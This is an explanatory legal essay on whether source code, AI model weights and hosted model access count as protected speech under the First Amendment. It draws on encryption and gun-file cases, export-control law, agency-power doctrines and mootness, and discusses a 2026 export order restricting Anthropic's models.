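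Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, an encryption program he wanted to publish and discuss with other researchers. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for him against the State Department's licensing rules in 1996 and the Commerce Department's in August 1997. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, her second order covered Bernstein and anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. Two weeks later she suspended the order while the government appealed.

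In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed with Patel, two to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to state their ideas precisely and to check one another's work. It therefore held that a license requirement for such code was a prior restraint without *Freedman*'s safeguards. Officials could refuse a license on vague national security grounds and had no firm deadline once a case reached the president, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The dissenting judge called encryption source code "a building tool" whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages, even if academics also used it to explain their work.

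The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion on September 30, 1999, less than five months after it was issued, so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government loosened its rules the following January, and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein went back to Patel to challenge the remaining rules. She dismissed the suit in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce some of them, and told him to return if the government made a concrete threat.

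Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court also said that judges should consider a program's function when weighing a restriction, and it chose intermediate scrutiny. Because the export rules that restricted posting such programs online had just changed, the court sent the case back without deciding whether either version was lawful.

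None of these suits permanently struck down the encryption controls. The government relaxed them itself, partly to avoid the risk of a more lasting defeat. Judge Patel ruled against the controls, but the government kept enforcing them during its appeal, and the appellate opinion supporting her no longer counts as precedent. Judge Richey upheld an earlier version. Of the three suits, only *Junger* produced a binding appellate ruling on speech. It established that source code is protected, but it did not rule out requiring a license for it.

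### Gun files and technical data

In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down files for printing a plastic pistol. It said posting them might count as exporting technical data without a license. The company sued, and a trial judge and then an appeals court refused to let it repost the files while the case went on. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that the dispute continued even after the company settled, because New Jersey stepped in. A 2018 state law made it a crime to send anyone in New Jersey digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun, unless the recipient has a manufacturer's license.

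The federal government also changed its position. Since 2020 the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) have controlled certain printer-ready gun files even after someone posts them online, although the regulations usually exclude published material. This exception suggests that the Commerce Department could write a rule to control certain model weights even after publication, though a developer could challenge that rule as a restraint on speech.

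In February 2026 the Third Circuit rejected Defense Distributed's challenge to the New Jersey law. The court agreed that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that it does not cover purely functional code, which has no expressive purpose or use. It disagreed with the Sixth Circuit's comparison of code to music because a score has no purely functional use. It found code more similar to navigation charts, which convey information but which other courts have treated as technical tools, more like a compass than a book.

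Under this ruling, a judge must consider the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what the code communicates. Defense Distributed lost because it had not explained what its files did or which of them the law covered, and it had turned down a chance to add those details. The court therefore did not decide whether gun files are speech.

In April, the Third Circuit refused to rehear its decision upholding New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files (Knapp, 2026). Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only with further signs of expression. In September, the justices told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026), though they request responses in many cases that they later decline. The Court has never ruled on whether software is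 speech, and a decision about gun files would probably guide judges on model weights too.

Stagg, a law firm that specializes in export controls, brought the other important case over technical data. It wanted to teach people about the State Department's arms export rules using examples of military data from bookstores and libraries. The department had said in 2013 that combining public data could produce a set that was no longer public, and in 2015 that data released without its approval did not count as public. The firm feared prosecution, since a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. It also objected that officials could refuse a license whenever they thought it "otherwise advisable", and that nobody could challenge a refusal under ordinary administrative law.

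The firm never got a ruling on that standard. In *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit concluded that the rules did not require a license for the planned talks and publications. The firm therefore faced no danger from the rules, and the court ordered the case dismissed. In practice this was a partial victory, because the firm could go ahead with its plans. A suit over hosted access to a model could end the same way. If a judge found that answering a foreigner's prompt is not an export, the developer would win without learning whether the First Amendment protects its model.

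### Whether model weights are speech

A Lawfare article argues that a language model has a claim to be treated as "pure speech" because it is built from human expression and is itself a model of expressive activity. On that view, restrictions on its weights would face strict scrutiny.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replies that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. Mark and Scher similarly think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not the trillions of numbers that training produces, because nobody discusses those numbers individually. They liken weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*.

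Comparing model weights to object code is reasonable, but precedent supports the comparison less than its proponents suggest. The *Bernstein* panel expressly gave no opinion on object code, because it had no evidence of how people used it. In *Corley*, the court presumed that object code can be speech when one programmer shares it with another. Weights therefore don't fall outside the First Amendment merely because most people can't read them.

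Under the Third Circuit's approach, the answer would depend on how people use a particular set of weights. A university group that publishes a small model so that other researchers can study how it stores facts is communicating with its peers, and the weights are part of the evidence for its findings. A company that publishes a frontier model for businesses to run has a weaker claim, because most of its users want the model to do work and will never examine the weights. But the company's weights are also useful to researchers, so a judge might hesitate to say that they have no expressive use.

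A court would most likely follow *Corley* by assuming that weights have some protection, then applying intermediate scrutiny because the government is worried about what the model can do. The government often wins under that test, but it would have to show that the restriction addresses a real danger and does not block much more than it needs to. A ban on one American model would be hard to defend if a Chinese model with the same abilities were already free to download.

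The government would have a harder time defending restrictions that judge models by their answers. Mark and Scher expect that some safety tests, such as checking whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon, might count as regulation of content and so face strict scrutiny. They think the government could still win, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack. The precedent helps the government argue that it may act before a disaster. But the case concerned help given directly to known terrorist organizations, whereas an open-weight release goes to everyone, and the Court stressed that people remained free to speak independently.

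### Hosted access and the right to receive answers

Customers with hosted access receive text, which looks much more like speech than weights do, but it is less clear whose speech it is. Mark and Scher suggest that an answer is usually an extension of the user's own speech, even if the user didn't expect it. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* is more doubtful, noting that ChatGPT may name Paul as the best Beatle when neither the user nor anyone at OpenAI agrees, so the answer is hard to describe as a message from one human to another.

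The First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. The Court was protecting the people who wanted to read the material, not its foreign authors. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases its case for protecting AI in part on a right to information, along with a right to editorial control. A user could similarly argue that the government may not cut off a model's answers, whoever their author is.

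This is probably the best speech argument for hosted access, though it cannot protect everything a person might learn from. Mark and Scher point out that the sound of a falling tree does not become speech because someone hears it. A listener's right normally depends on a speaker who wants to communicate, and a developer that trains its model to answer in a particular way can fairly claim to be that speaker. The claim is weaker when the model is operating a customer's computer than when it is explaining a court ruling.

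The June order would have complicated a listener's case because its terms restricted only foreigners. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Anthropic could still have claimed a right to communicate with foreign audiences, and its foreign employees in California have speech rights while they live in the United States. American users also lost access, but the government could have replied that Anthropic chose to cut off their access.

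A judge deciding whether to suspend an order would probably treat hosted access more generously than open-weight release. If the government later wins, a company can close a hosted service again, but it cannot recall published weights. The trial judge in Stagg's case refused an early injunction because the firm would not say what data it planned to use, and she felt she had to assume "the worst case scenario". Many judges would do the same with weights that officials call dangerous, even though publishing a file looks more like traditional publishing than running an online service does.

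### Safeguards for a licensing system

Vagle argues that the government should build First Amendment protections into any system for licensing model weights, whether or not the weights turn out to be speech. *Freedman* and the later cases indicate what those protections would be. The table compares these protections with the rules that the *Bernstein* panel rejected and with the June letter.

| Safeguard | Encryption rules in *Bernstein* | June 2026 letter |
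|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Vague national security and foreign policy grounds | A stated risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, without evidence or conditions for lifting the order |
| Prompt decision | No firm deadline once a case reached the president | No end date |
| Judicial review | None of a refused license | Very limited |
| Burden on the government | The applicant had to seek permission | Anthropic had to seek permission |

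If a court applied the full *Freedman* requirements, the letter would almost certainly fail. The government would argue that it did not need these safeguards because it was restricting a dangerous product without regard to any message. That argument may be right, but the government cannot know until a judge rules, and by then it may have built a licensing system that depends on it.

Vagle's advice is therefore sensible for the government as well as for developers. Setting a written standard and a deadline would take officials little effort, and judges can examine classified evidence in private. A quick decision would be the hardest safeguard to provide, because testing a new model properly may take longer than a court would consider brief.

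### Whether the agency had the power

A developer can avoid the speech question by arguing that Congress never authorized the order. This argument became stronger in 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. For 40 years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. They must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still give weight to an agency's view if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time.

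The June letter would do badly on those criteria. It gave no reason for treating use of a hosted model as an export, and it was in tension with the Commerce Department's 2014 opinion on online software. Congress also defined "export" in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), in much the same terms as the regulations. According to Harvard Law Review, it is doubtful that hosted access fits either definition.

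Exporters have difficulty getting a judge to review the Commerce Department's export decisions. People normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful or arbitrary decisions. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts the department's export decisions from most of that law, including its provisions on judicial review. *Loper Bright* rests largely on those provisions, so it is uncertain how much the ruling helps exporters.

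Challengers can still bring constitutional claims or claim that an agency has plainly exceeded its powers. The second kind of claim is very hard to win, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared it to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in football. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese company sued to get off the Entity List. The D.C. Circuit held that ECRA rules out an ordinary administrative challenge and that the company had to show a clear violation of a statutory command, which it could not do.

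Legion sued over the June order in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit's decision is binding. A judge could have thought the government misread "export" and still let the order stand because the mistake was not clear enough. Legion's better argument might have been that the department skipped the process ECRA requires for identifying an emerging technology, since a missing step is easier to prove than a wrong interpretation.

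The major questions doctrine is another way to challenge the government's authority. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court said that the Environmental Protection Agency needed clear permission from Congress before it could push power companies to switch from coal to other sources. Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to a government approval system for AI models, and cite private investment of more than $100 billion in AI in 2024 alone. The doctrine less obviously applies to a letter about two models from one company. In 2025 Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. That defense of the government's authority is weaker since the Court's February 2026 ruling on emergency tariffs, which also concerned foreign commerce.

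Due process gives developers a more modest protection. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that before the president ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon, the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Anthropic could have made a similar argument in June, since it already had paying customers when officials gave it an unexplained deadline. The Northern District of California later accepted a due process claim by Anthropic in the supply-chain case. A developer that has not yet released its model would find it harder to say what the government had taken away. Even a successful claim may bring only an explanation and a chance to reply, after which officials can reissue the same order.

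A developer could also argue that the government was punishing it for its public criticism. This claim would not depend on whether model weights are speech, because the criticism itself would be the protected speech. Anthropic won on this ground in California but not before the D.C. Circuit, so it is an uncertain defense for other companies.

### How withdrawing an order ends a case

Federal courts may decide only live disputes. If the government lifts a restriction, the plaintiff usually has nothing left to win, and the judge dismisses the case as moot. The encryption suits weakened when officials changed the rules, and Legion dropped its case after Anthropic's models became available again. This result helps the government even when it is unintended. The government can keep a restriction in place for weeks or years, lift it when a damaging decision seems likely, and retain the power to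 impose it again.

The courts have some protection against this tactic. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and said that, based on the information it then had, it would not put him back. The Supreme Court unanimously let his suit continue because the government had not shown that it wouldn't list him again. The decision would have helped Legion if it had continued its suit.

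A claim for money can also keep a case from becoming moot, as it did when inventors under secrecy orders sued for compensation. ECRA gives exporters no similar right to sue for compensation. Defense Distributed's case over code for homemade pistols is still live because New Jersey has not repealed the criminal statute that restricts the code. That case may therefore give the Supreme Court its first chance to decide whether code is speech.
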